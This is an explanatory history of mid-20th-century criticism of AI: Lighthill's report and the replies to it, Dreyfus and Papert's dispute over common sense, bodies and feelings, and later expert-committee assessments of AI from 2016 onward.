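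McCarthy replied that the aircraft landing system had an easier job than a pilot does. Radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. A machine would need AI methods to land without radio on a dirt strip that it had to find for itself and that might have cows or potholes on it. Driving a car in traffic would be harder still, and he conceded that AI was nowhere near ready for it. The landing system did show that engineers often succeed by changing the surroundings to suit the machine, and it was fair of Lighthill to remind a funding council of this, but it was not evidence about problems whose surroundings nobody can control.

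Lighthill found good progress in machine reading of printed and typed characters, though the task had proved surprisingly difficult and the new methods did not yet compete with conventional ones. He judged handwriting far harder than print. Speech recognition worked only with a very small vocabulary, and he considered the large sums that sponsors had spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". He adopted the ALPAC report's negative verdict on machine translation and said that later developments had not changed it. Needham agreed that translation had failed as a technology but denied that it had been worthless as research, since people working on it had recognised early on the importance of exact procedures and heuristics.

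Theorem proving raised hopes in the 1950s and early 1960s because mathematical logic supplied step-by-step procedures for finding proofs. But computers could not handle the number of possible steps, and researchers turned to programs that stored knowledge about how people solve the problems. Lighthill's best example of success in category A was the chemistry program DENDRAL, which listed the possible structures of a compound in order of plausibility.

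Lighthill thought that category C had helped psychologists discard theories that could not be made to work as programs. The only achievement he named was the visual buffer store, a brief memory that holds what the eye has just seen. Sutherland objected that psychologists had borrowed the idea from computer science and then proved it with experiments that used no computer programs.

In category B, robots with a camera and a mechanical hand had disappointed even their builders. They needed a great deal of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes, and coordinating hand and eye was a formidable engineering problem even at a level that an octopus can learn. Many theorists had therefore given up the hardware and worked on puzzles in imaginary worlds, where programs did well only when people had given them substantial knowledge about the particular puzzle.

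Lighthill considered chess a fair test because computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular victory to advertise their machines and had spent considerable sums on the programs. He found the results after some 25 years discouraging and credited the programs' limited success to their scoring formulas. McCarthy, who had bet £250 that programs would play better than experienced amateurs by 1978, replied that the first chess programmers had also thought the formula mattered most, until experiments proved them wrong. Programs usually blundered because they had not examined a line of play, not because they had scored a position badly. This correction weakens Lighthill's explanation of why the programs lost, but it doesn't change their poor results.

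Lighthill had the most trouble with Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at MIT, and he added a postscript about it. Winograd had written a program that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out instructions, queried those that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about where the blocks were and had been. After reading the thesis, some researchers had regained their faith in a unified field of AI. Lighthill praised the thesis warmly but thought it mattered mainly to the study of human language, in category C. He noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks.

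Lighthill warned against generalizing from the single success of Winograd's thesis. Sutherland thought this particularly unfair, because Winograd had drawn on ten years of earlier work in category B, including programming languages that other people had developed. Sutherland was right that the thesis was not an isolated success. But Lighthill's doubt about whether such a program could ever discuss a much wider range of subjects was more serious, and neither man had evidence that could resolve it.

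### The combinatorial explosion

The doubt rested on the combinatorial explosion, which Sutherland put as a formula. If a program has *n* choices at each step and must look *r* steps ahead, the first step gives *n* possibilities, each of these leads to *n* more, and so on, so that

number of paths = *n* × *n* × … × *n* (*r* times) = *n*^*r*

A common estimate is that an average chess position has 35 legal moves. If every position had that many, a program looking four moves ahead, two by each player, would have to examine 35⁴ = 1,500,625 sequences. Looking eight moves ahead would square that number, to about 2.25 trillion. At a million sequences per second, the first search would take 1.5 seconds and the second about 26 days.

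Michie's list of AI's achievements included alpha-beta pruning, a method that lets a program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move. Suppose the program has found a move that leads to an even game, then considers another move and finds that the opponent has a reply that wins a rook. It can drop the second move without looking at any other replies, because the opponent could always choose the one that wins the rook.

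The largest possible saving is easy to work out. To be sure that a move is worth what it seems to be, the program has to establish two things. It must show that the player can get at least this result, which means fixing one good move at each of the player's four turns and checking all 35 replies at each of the opponent's four turns, or 35⁴ sequences. It must also show that the opponent can hold the player to this result, which takes another 35⁴ sequences with the roles reversed. The single sequence in which both sides play their best moves appears in both counts, so the total is

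35⁴ + 35⁴ − 1 = 3,001,249

That is about 3 million sequences instead of 2.25 trillion, and the answer is the same. But the program saves this much only if it tries the best move first in every position. If it always tries the worst first, it saves nothing. To order moves well, the program needs some advance idea of which are promising, and a heuristic supplies it.

Even perfect pruning only slows the combinatorial explosion. With it, looking two moves further ahead multiplies the work by 35 instead of 1,225, so the program can look about twice as far ahead for the same effort. A computer a thousand times faster then gains almost four extra moves instead of two.

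Lighthill cared most about large stores of knowledge, where the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Suppose a program has to find which group of its stored facts answers a question, and any group might be the right one. Each new fact doubles the number of groups, because every existing group can either include it or not. Twenty facts form about a million groups, and forty form about a trillion. No computer is fast enough to try every combination of the facts an ordinary adult knows.

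Lighthill's critics agreed that the number of possibilities in a search can grow too fast for a computer to check them all. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had recognised this problem, the combinatorial explosion, from the beginning, though he admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about heuristics for proving theorems. Sutherland said that AI would be a dull subject if computers could achieve intelligence through huge searches alone.

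Lighthill and Sutherland disagreed about what followed from people having to write the heuristics. Lighthill thought it a serious setback to the more extreme hopes for AI, because the intelligence in such programs was human. Sutherland thought this was irrelevant, since learning how to express knowledge so that a machine can use it was one of the purposes of basic research. Needham mentioned a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael as an example of a general result. It deals with a program that uses estimates of the remaining distance to search for the shortest route. If the estimates are never too high, the program is sure to find the shortest route without checking every route. The theorem holds for any kind of route, but somebody still has to provide the estimates.

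The combinatorial explosion proves that blind search cannot produce general intelligence. Lighthill's pessimism about general systems also depends on the assumption that people will always have to supply knowledge by hand, one subject at a time. The record up to 1972 supported this assumption, and even Sutherland conceded that there was no solution in sight to making a program create its own heuristics. But the assumption was based on existing programs, so it was less certain than the mathematical limit on blind search. Sutherland called Lighthill's conclusion about large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith" and said that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go.

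### What Lighthill forecast

Lighthill limited his forecasts to the 20th century because he considered anything later too uncertain to base a research decision on. In 1972 he received optimistic letters, whose writers he didn't name, suggesting that machines might surpass people by 2000. The letters also described AI as another step in the general process of evolution and raised the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s, with a store of knowledge as large as a human being's. He thought such predictions justified comparing AI's past promises with its results. Sutherland replied that other people's wild forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of the work.

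His own forecasts are scattered through the survey, and he was often reporting what researchers had told him.

| Subject | Forecast, in his words or close to them | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Recognition "appears completely out of reach" | None given |
| Machine translation | Poor prospects for programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable | None given |
| Conversation on many subjects | The combinatorial explosion would oppose it "violently", and it could be out of practical reach | None given |
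| Teaching programs that use ordinary language | Not the right decade to begin research on applying them | 1970s |
| Robots with hand and eye | "Negligible hope of approaching human levels", according to some robot researchers | None given |
| General learning systems with a large store of knowledge | Unrealistic to expect | To 2000 |
| A general-purpose problem solver | "Seems as remote as ever" | None given |
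| Planning and decision programs | Always serious difficulties in establishing that the output must be acceptable | Always |
| Cervical smears | Automatic analysis by conventional methods now seems achievable | None given |
| Factory assembly | May well be one of the most promising areas of automation | Next 25 years |
| Theorem proving | Gains from observing in far more detail how mathematicians prove theorems | Next 25 years |
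| Computer studies of the brain and mind | Substantial advances | Next 25 years |
| The brain's ability to organise itself | Clever software may never reproduce it | None given |
| General-purpose robots | Increasingly disappointing, while more practical or scientific robots join A or C | Next 25 years |
| AI as a field | Splits into its parts, slowly but at an increasing rate | Next 25 years |

The remark on planning programs is unusual because it has no end date and concerns trust rather than ability. Even if a program produced excellent plans, its users would find it difficult to establish that it must always do so. Lighthill also made a claim of principle about emotion, which differs in kind from everything in the table.

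Lighthill was most confident that the field would split. He expected researchers in A to draw closer to engineers and those in C to psychologists and biologists, because programs succeeded to the extent that their makers knew the subject in detail. He cited a £40 million Japanese programme for automating factory assembly as a sign of the trend. He expected successful groups to gain prestige from these closer ties, and B to lose prestige and then money. He was making this forecast to a funder, and it was partly about what funders would do.

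Lighthill expected striking successes in only some areas of category A. He advised that any area had a much better chance if its researchers worked closely with the people who would use the results, which agrees with the belief that Agar traces through Lighthill's career. His forecasts are less gloomy than his reputation suggests, because he was hopeful about specialised programs, though almost entirely pessimistic about general ones.

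### The BBC debate

The dispute reached television in 1973, when the BBC recorded a debate before an invited audience at the Royal Institution in London. *BBC TV* (2017), from the University of Edinburgh's AI applications institute (AIAI), dates the broadcast debate to June. The programme was listed as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, a neuropsychologist from Bristol, opposed him, and the chemist Sir George Porter chaired the debate.

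The motion was narrower than the survey. It concerned whether computers, even very large ones, could give robots anything like human intelligence, and did not cover how the Council should divide its money. This suited Lighthill, because his case against predictions of human-like robots by 2000 was stronger than his case that basic AI research was not a science.

In his speaking notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), McCarthy tried to move the argument back to the science. He wrote that to refute Lighthill, it should be enough to show that there are real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments can answer them. His examples included how to search a tree of possibilities and how to represent what somebody else knows. He quoted the Soviet computer scientist Alexander Kronrod's description of chess as the drosophila of AI, and asked whether Lighthill would rather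 do genetics on elephants. Geneticists breed drosophila, the fruit fly, because it is small and reproduces fast.

McCarthy also asked why anyone should declare the field a failure after only 25 years, when making machines as intelligent as people might take a long time. His request for patience is reasonable, but it gives a funder no way to tell slow progress from none. His notes do offer a rough test in a list of legitimate complaints against AI. Too many researchers, he wrote, were satisfied to make a computer do something no machine had done before, and did not design their experiments to contribute to a theory. In his written review he called this fault the "look ma, no hands" disease. By this standard much of category B deserved criticism as bad basic research, whereas Lighthill had objected to its being basic research at all.

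### Funding after the report

Lighthill gave the Council no costed recommendations. He supported category A and category C in principle, and removed all specific comments on British research from the published version. Sutherland wanted anyone in Britain capable of a real contribution to basic AI to have generous support for five to seven years and a DEC-10 to use. Even he advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because there were too few first-class researchers to use it well.

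Eleven American researchers, including Nilsson, wrote to Flowers in protest in May 1973, and Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute did the same in June. The introduction to the archived edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and at the Council. Research continued, but there was no other major national effort until 1982. According to the usual account, the government ended support for AI at most British universities because of Lighthill's survey.

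Agar is cautious about that account, writing that people "have held" the criticisms to be a major cause of the slowdown. The slowdown also had other causes. Sutherland had written in August 1972, before the Council published anything, that Britain had little first-class basic work and that much of it was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. Michie rejected this and cited Nilsson's favourable assessment of his Edinburgh unit in response. Agar also quotes James Fleck, who studied the growth of British AI and found that the Edinburgh group's publicity and freedom from teaching attracted hostility from local departments with heavy teaching loads.

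It is therefore hard to say how much of the decline Lighthill caused. His survey gave doubtful officials a distinguished scientist's reasons for caution, and its publication turned a local argument over a computer and a department into a public judgment of the whole field. The field was easy to damage in this way because it was small and concentrated in a few places. But the survey does not explain why British basic research was already weak, and it did not oblige the Council to reject the advice of its own panel or of Sutherland.

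Lighthill denied that he had done any harm. In November 1982 he wrote to John Kingman, then head of the renamed Science and Engineering Research Council, that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie moved to the sidelines. He named the university's then-current and former principals as witnesses. Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty.

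British policy on AI research was changing by 1982. That September the research council held a review meeting on intelligent knowledge-based systems, which are programs that hold a large amount of expert knowledge and reason with it. The council accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of the Alvey Programme. In October Needham, who had supported Lighthill in 1973, and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer submitted a separate review of British AI research. They recommended significantly improving Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

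Some of the new money went to programs with detailed knowledge of a particular subject, the kind Lighthill had said worked. He still disliked the direction of AI policy, and complained to Kingman about people who wanted the field to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry. In 1986 he told an interviewer that AI had developed very much as he had forecast.

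## Arguments that machines lack common sense, a body and feelings

The ALPAC committee and Lighthill reasoned mostly from what programs had done, but some critics started from what intelligence requires and concluded that computers could never have it. Their main arguments concern common sense (the everyday knowledge that people use without stating it), embodiment (having a body that senses and acts in the physical world) and feeling. Each argument starts from a fact about people, so it may show that a machine cannot do something, or only that people do it differently.

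### Common sense and the box in the pen

In a 1960 survey of machine translation for an American sponsor, Bar-Hillel argued that a translator needs knowledge of the world. Dreyfus quoted the argument at length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Bar-Hillel's example is a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen", and John is very happy. For simplicity, Bar-Hillel supposed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing pen and an enclosure where small children play.

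1. Anyone who knows English well takes "pen" here to mean a playpen.
2. Readers do this because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which no dictionary or grammar tells them.
3. A program would need the same knowledge. The next sentence might depend on some quite different fact, so the program would need everything that people know.
4. The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite, so nobody can supply them all.
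5. Therefore no program can reliably choose the right meaning, and no machine can translate as well as a person.

*Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an early 1970s report by Lehmann and Stachowitz for the US Air Force, included Bar-Hillel's explanation that by 100 per cent quality he meant the work of an average human translator, mistakes and all. But he argued that machines could not meet this standard even in principle. He wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" could settle the meaning of "pen", except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

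The weakest premise is that people know infinitely many facts. Many facts follow from others, so a program need not store each one separately. A program that stores a typical size for each of 10,000 kinds of object can work out which is bigger for any of 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. People's brains are finite too, so whatever people know must also rest on a finite store.

Dreyfus saw that the argument did not require an infinite number of facts. Even if the facts were only very numerous, he wrote, neither a person nor a machine could search a list of them whenever a word was ambiguous. The MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert replied that nobody reads a whole telephone directory to find a number. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert pointed to specialised research by computer scientists on handling large quantities of information. A program can find a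 name in an alphabetical directory of a million names in about 20 looks, by opening it in the middle and repeatedly halving the part that remains. If the names were in random order, it would need half a million looks on average.

This answers the objection about speed. But someone using a directory already knows which name to look for, and nothing in "The box was in the pen" shows that the useful fact is about size. The hard part is identifying the relevant kind of fact, and in the 1960s nobody on either side of the dispute knew how people do it.

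Bar-Hillel also wrote that machines would never translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word", an exception that is hard to reconcile with his phrase "no imaginable program". If a program could learn about the world, nobody would have to type in the facts, so his argument is strongest against programs whose makers enter all the knowledge by hand. Dreyfus agreed that a translating machine would have to learn about the world, but he denied that learning would remove the difficulty, because he thought that learning a language already requires the human abilities that programs lacked.

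The Texas researchers Lehmann and Stachowitz were more hopeful than Bar-Hillel. They consulted 20 specialists and concluded that good translations were possible in the near future, partly because they changed the standard and judged quality by who was reading and for what purpose. The head of Russian translation at the Oak Ridge laboratory had reported that American scientists readily understood even crude translations of Russian articles, which Lehmann and Stachowitz attributed to the technical culture that scientists everywhere share. This is a good case for translating physics papers by machine, but it does not refute Bar-Hillel, because it leaves out the texts that need the most common sense.

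To refute Bar-Hillel, a program would have to pick the right meaning in many new sentences like "The box was in the pen", with nobody editing the results. One correct answer would prove nothing, since a guess is right half the time, but a program that guessed would get 20 in a row right only about once in a million attempts. The sentences should also require different kinds of knowledge. "The ink was in the pen" is possible with either kind of pen, so a reader has to know what ink is for. A program might pass without ever comparing sizes, for instance by learning that "pen" usually means a playpen when "toy" is nearby. Bar-Hillel's conclusion would then be false, though he could still be right about how people read the sentence.

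### What Dreyfus thought programs left out

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made a similar case against AI as a whole. His brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert through Stuart to evaluate its new AI programme, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. Hubert gave a talk there in August 1964, and RAND issued the resulting paper in December 1965 with a note that the views were his own.

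Dreyfus began by comparing predictions about AI with its results. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1960 the chess program that Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus found that in problem solving and translation, too, early success on easy cases was followed by very little progress. He thought the programs had been defeated by problems that people avoid by handling information differently, and he described three human abilities that programs lacked.

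Fringe consciousness is awareness of things a person is not attending to. Dreyfus quoted a chess player who, thinking aloud while choosing a move, noticed that a rook was undefended and then worked through ways to attack it. Dreyfus argued that working through the moves resembles a program's search but noticing the rook does not. The player had not checked the pieces one after another, and Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move. In Dreyfus's account, the player's dim awareness of the whole board makes one part of it look worth attention.

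Insight, as psychologists use the word, is the ability to tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that used only essential operations to plan its solutions to logic problems. They had first sorted its 12 permitted operations into eight essential ones, such as reducing "P or P" to "P", and four inessential ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". Dreyfus pointed out that this sorting took insight and that the programmers had done it before the program started.

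Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to make a meaning only as exact as the situation requires. For example, "stand near me" means something different to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, where it might mean a mile away. Neither listener needs an exact distance.

Dreyfus used these abilities to sort intelligent activities into four areas, with a forecast for each.

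| Area | Dreyfus's examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Association by repetition | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, recognising complex patterns in noise | Slight |
| Everyday activity without fixed rules | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None |

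This forecast is specific enough to check easily, and few reviewers of the period made one like it. A digital computer that solved riddles or translated ordinary prose as well as people do would be evidence against the forecast.

His main argument about everyday activity has four steps.

1. A digital computer can work only with separate, definite and unambiguous pieces of information.
2. In everyday life, nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter. A racegoer usually considers the age of a horse, its jockey and its past races, but the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner.
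3. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, and a program that leaves some out will sometimes fail where an intelligent person succeeds.
4. Therefore a digital computer cannot match people at everyday activities.

The third step sets a standard for the machine that people do not meet. Papert replied that any man who is not "superhumanly quick-witted, well-informed and objective" will also sometimes do worse than someone else. He called this mistake the superhuman human fallacy. Most racegoers know nothing about a horse's allergies, and they lose money too. The argument does show that no finite machine can take everything into account, but people can't either.

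The first step confuses the marks a computer stores with what they stand for. Papert compared these marks to the letter *x* in algebra, a definite symbol that can stand for an unknown number. Similarly, a program could store the exact number 0.9 as the probability that "pen" means a playpen, and leave the meaning undecided until it had read more.

Dreyfus allowed that a machine other than a digital computer might be intelligent. He endorsed a suggestion by the engineer Claude Shannon that pattern recognition might need a computer that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. He also accepted that the brain is a physical device, so a digital computer could in principle simulate it. He dismissed this possibility because nobody knew the equations, and because solving them for even the simplest reaction in the brain would take a prohibitively long time. Here his argument about what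 is possible in principle depends on a practical forecast about brain science and the speed of computers.

In a later essay, the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus contrasted two schools of AI research. One used logic to manipulate symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other used statistics to simulate interacting nerve cells and took learning as its model. Simulated nerve cells can run on an ordinary digital computer, and nobody has to write rules for the task they learn. Success by the second school would therefore refute Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 forecast about digital computers, even if he was right that the first school would fail.

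### Papert's answer

Papert replied to Dreyfus in an internal MIT memo in January 1968. He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding almost every program he discussed, and of thinking a problem unsolvable whenever the most obvious method failed. Much of the memo is abusive, but some of its claims can be checked with arithmetic.

Dreyfus had classed draughts as a simple system and chess as a complex one, partly because a program could explore all possibilities in draughts to a depth of "as many as twenty moves". A draughts player has about seven legal moves on average, but Papert assumed only five. Twenty moves then give 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. A computer that examined a million of them a second would need three years to choose one move. Papert conceded that Dreyfus might have meant 20 moves or fewer, but in that case chess programs could do the same. The two games therefore differed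 in degree, and Dreyfus's boundary between them did not mark a limit on what computers could do.

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert later arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and the program beat him soundly. An AI newsletter reprinted the game with Dreyfus's sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had described existing programs and had not made a prediction. That was true, and the description may have been correct when he wrote it. But he had also used the poor record of chess programs as evidence that a limit was near, so the loss weakened his case.

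Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier to an intelligent machine. Turing barriers are things that no finite machine can do. Theory barriers are gaps in what researchers know. Economic barriers are shortages of money and equipment, and people barriers are shortages of talented researchers. He thought Dreyfus had mistaken ordinary shortages for a Turing barrier. One of his examples was machines that read print. In 1959 Bar-Hillel had passed on an estimate that a reliable and versatile print reader would take about five years, and Dreyfus noted in 1965 that none was in sight. Papert answered that building one was simple in principle, but making it cheaper than a human typist was difficult. By 1968, he wrote, several dozen kinds were on sale.

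Papert was less convincing when he defended his colleagues' optimism. He wrote that it was easier to accuse the leaders of the field, especially Simon, of understating its prospects than of exaggerating them. But Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and that deadline had passed two months earlier without one. Dreyfus's arguments for a limit were poor, but he was right that the leading researchers had promised far too much.

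Papert and Bar-Hillel both thought that an intelligent machine would need a great deal of knowledge. Papert wrote that a machine would have to know about light, shadow, perspective and the stability of objects just to see the world. He said the knowledge required went "not to infinity", but perhaps beyond what one programmer could put into one computer of the time. He and Bar-Hillel disagreed about whether anyone could ever supply enough knowledge, and in 1968 there was no evidence to settle the question.

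### The argument from the body

Dreyfus mentioned the body only in a footnote in 1965. He wrote that even an exact simulation of the brain might not be intelligent if the body plays a crucial role, as the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty had held. He took up the argument in a 1967 article and expanded it in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*.

1. People deal with the world mainly through bodily skills. A learner driver or dancer follows rules slowly and awkwardly, and later performs without thinking of any rules.
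2. The body and its needs place a person in a situation, where some things matter and the rest recede into the background. The person does not have to sort through a list of facts to find out what is relevant.
3. A digital computer has no such body or needs, and has to work from explicit facts and rules.
4. Therefore it cannot have the kind of intelligence that people have.

Dreyfus took a point from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that makes the second step clearer. If a teacher points at a table and says "brown" to a child who has no language yet, the child cannot tell whether the word means the colour, the shape, the size or the kind of object. Wittgenstein thought children learn such words because they share activities and interests with the teacher, and what they are doing together makes the meaning clear.

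This argument is plausible as an account of how children learn, but it does not show that there is no other way to learn. Someone who heard "brown" applied to thousands of different things could work out what they had in common. Robots are also a problem for the argument, because they have bodies in the ordinary sense. Dreyfus needed to show that a robot controlled by a digital computer would still lack the right kind of body. He relied on the premise that a digital computer can only process explicit, definite facts, which was already the weak point of his argument about everyday activity.

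In the 1967 article, Dreyfus also made a more practical argument, about calculation time. A mechanical arm at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. A more flexible arm would need even more calculation, and a robot playing ping-pong would have to finish its calculations before the ball arrived. He found the outlook "not very promising".

Papert, who knew the equipment, explained that the delay came from the robot's electronic eye. The eye was slow, but the researchers had chosen it because they could direct it at any point and easily change its programs. They had already cut the delay to a tenth while the article was in press, and a different eye would reduce it to a fraction of a second. Dreyfus had mistaken a temporary fault for a permanent one. The same robot had caught a ball thrown to it, though catching a ball that is easy to see is much easier than playing ping-pong against a person.

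The argument covers both understanding the physical world and acting in it, and these need separate tests. If a system with no body could soundly answer new questions about everyday objects, such as whether a full mug will spill if someone carries it upstairs in a bag, that would show that understanding does not require a body. If a digitally controlled robot learned to do housework in homes it had never seen, that would show that bodily skill does not require a living body. If a machine passed only the first test, Dreyfus would be wrong about language but might still be right about skill.

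### Robots as a way to find the hard problems

Stuart Sutherland, in his reply to the survey in Lighthill and colleagues, argued that AI researchers need robots, though he did not claim that intelligence needs a body. In his view, only a machine that takes its input directly from the real world, and acts on that world, can show researchers which problems they have overlooked. A person who types a description of a scene into a computer has already done an enormous amount of processing without noticing it.

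Sutherland's example was what researchers called dirty pictures. They had not realised how messy most images are until they tried to make machines process raw images of solid objects. A program that looks for the edges of a block finds lines that are not edges, and misses some that are. Sutherland explained that finding all the lines first, then the surfaces, then the objects therefore does not work, and that the program has to use knowledge about objects at every stage. For example, if the most likely shape has an edge where the program has found no line, it should go back to the picture and look for traces of one. Researchers who had worked on reading print had met a milder form of the problem, but did not have to deal with lighting and depth.

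Sutherland and Dreyfus both noticed that people often do the difficult part before the program starts. Dreyfus concluded that no digital computer could do that part, while Sutherland saw it as the next thing to work on. Sutherland's conclusion is safer because it requires no claim about what will never happen.

But he proved less than he claimed. The example of the dirty pictures shows that a machine needs real images, which a camera can supply without an arm. He gave no similar example of a problem that researchers found only because their machine moved things. His claim would be doubtful if researchers who used only recorded data, such as photographs, met all the difficulties that robot builders met. It would be right if programs that did well on recorded data kept failing in new ways once they controlled a robot.

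### Feelings

In one paragraph of his survey, Lighthill argued that intellect without emotional drives and relationships achieves little and has "no way of seeing which are the right problems". He added the passage to show how much the optimists had left out, and compared them to steeplechase riders who had failed at the first fence and were ignoring the rest. He then judged the robot builders by their own aims, so his verdict on them does not depend on this argument. Sutherland, Needham and Longuet-Higgins did not respond to the passage in their published comments.

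Lighthill conflated three claims: that feelings motivate people, that feelings select their goals, and that people need feelings to deal with one another. They need to be considered separately because some are stronger than others.

Lighthill also made the claim about motivation in his remarks on chess, where he asked whether a computer's great speed would outweigh a human player's ability to recognise patterns, flexibility, capacity to learn and "emotional drive to win". In chess, people need that drive only to keep up their effort, because concentration is tiring and there are pleasanter things to do. A program has neither difficulty and searches for the highest-scoring move on every turn, even late in a game it is losing. By Lighthill's own account, programs without any wish to win already played as well as county club players, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat a world champion who badly wanted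 to win.

The claim may be stronger for work with no fixed procedure. A determined person who is stuck will learn a new method, ask for help or start again from another direction, while a program of 1972 stopped when its instructions ran out. But a system without feelings that kept finding new approaches to a long, difficult task unprompted would count against the claim even for this kind of work.

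Lighthill's claim about goals is more serious, because reasoning can show how to reach a goal without showing whether the goal is worth reaching. He gave no argument for it beyond the comparison with people, but Dreyfus had supplied one in 1965. Dreyfus argued that a program has to know what is essential to a problem before it can plan. If a second program works this out, it has to know what is essential to its own task, and so on without end, unless a programmer steps in. People stop the regress because they have needs. A need often begins as a vague sense that something is wrong, and the person learns what they needed only when some action relieves it. Someone restless in a stuffy room may not realize they needed air until they open a window. Dreyfus concluded that nobody can give a computer such needs as definite data at the outset.

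This shows that goals have to come from somewhere other than planning, in people as well as machines. People get hunger and curiosity from evolution and upbringing, not from reasoning, and a programmer can likewise give a machine a goal to start from. Dreyfus accepted that the regress ends if the programmer supplies the distinction between what is essential and what is not. A machine might also learn what people value from a record of their choices, although its sense of what matters would then come from beings who feel. Lighthill would probably have made the same point, since he attributed the intelligence in chess programs to people.

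The modest claim is that a machine without feelings depends on people for its goals. That was true of every program Lighthill reviewed, but it did not make them useless, because people could choose the problems. The strong claim is that such a machine could never tell a good problem from a poor one. To test this, researchers could mix problems that a machine chose with problems that scientists chose, ask experts who did not know the source to rate them, and wait some years to see which led to useful results. If the machine's choices did as well as the scientists', the strong claim would be wrong.

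Lighthill claims that someone who cannot relate to other people will achieve little in the world, however clever. Much work does depend on noticing that a colleague is offended or a customer is frightened, but people can notice a feeling without sharing it at the time. A nurse who is not afraid of needles can calm a patient who is. This does not prove that a machine with no feelings could do the same, because the nurse has been afraid of other things.

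Papert warned against confusing whether a machine can do a job with whether its inner experience would resemble a person's. Lighthill's claim was about effectiveness, so the test is whether people get what they need from the machine. Researchers could have it advise patients or mediate disputes, then compare the results with those of skilled people in the same role. They would have to tell some participants that the adviser or mediator was a machine, because people may confide less in something they believe cannot care about them. If the machine did well only when people thought it was human, Lighthill would be partly right.

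## Committees of experts from 2016 to 2026

Lighthill and Dreyfus each wrote alone, so critics could blame their conclusions on one man's ignorance or taste. From 2016 the best-known assessments of AI came from groups, either in official reviews for the US government or in the expert reviews of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study (AI100). A group's conclusions are harder to dismiss, and its members can correct one another's mistakes, but the way they reach agreement weakens their forecasts.

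### How a committee reaches a joint judgement

Someone outside the committee usually picks its questions and members. At AI100, the standing committee, chaired by Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, frames the questions and recruits the panels from people who build AI systems or study their effects on society. Members of such panels typically divide up the subjects, comment on one another's drafts and negotiate wording that everyone can accept.

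In 2008 and 2009, a panel of the main American scientific society for AI tried to assess the field's long-term future. The panel's questions proved too large for one study, so the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed AI100, a programme lasting a century. Stanford accepted the proposal in 2014.

Consensus reports by expert committees are good at establishing what informed people believe at a given time. A roboticist on the committee will correct a linguist's careless sentence about robots, and a claim that every member signs is unlikely to be one person's pet idea. Such reports are much worse at conveying doubt. Suppose five members put the chance of general AI within 20 years at 2, 5, 5, 10 and 40 per cent. All five can sign a sentence that calls it unlikely, but a minister who reads that sentence will not learn that the average estimate is 12.4 per cent or that one member put the chance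 at 40 per cent.

Adding members helps less than one might expect, because experts in the same field read the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians can work out how many independent opinions a group is worth. If the members' errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ, then for a group of *n* people who average their forecasts

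independent opinions = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 17 is equivalent to 17 ÷ 9, or about 1.9, independent opinions, and a panel of 12 to about 1.8. A panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than 2. The 0.5 is only illustrative, and real panels negotiate words instead of averaging numbers, but the formula explains why a dozen experts can all miss the same thing.

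Long reports with many authors may also contradict themselves. The 2026 AI100 panel wrote that AI's effect does not yet show in economic statistics, but Infobae noticed that in another chapter the panel treated American productivity in 2025 as an early sign of that effect.

### The White House report of 2016

In October 2016 a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee's members were government officials, but they had held public workshops and read 161 written responses to a request for comments, so the report included outside opinion as well as their own.

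The officials divided AI into two kinds. Narrow AI handled specific applications, such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI was a hypothetical future system that would behave at least as intelligently as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. They saw a "broad chasm" between the two and wrote that general AI would not arrive for "at least decades".

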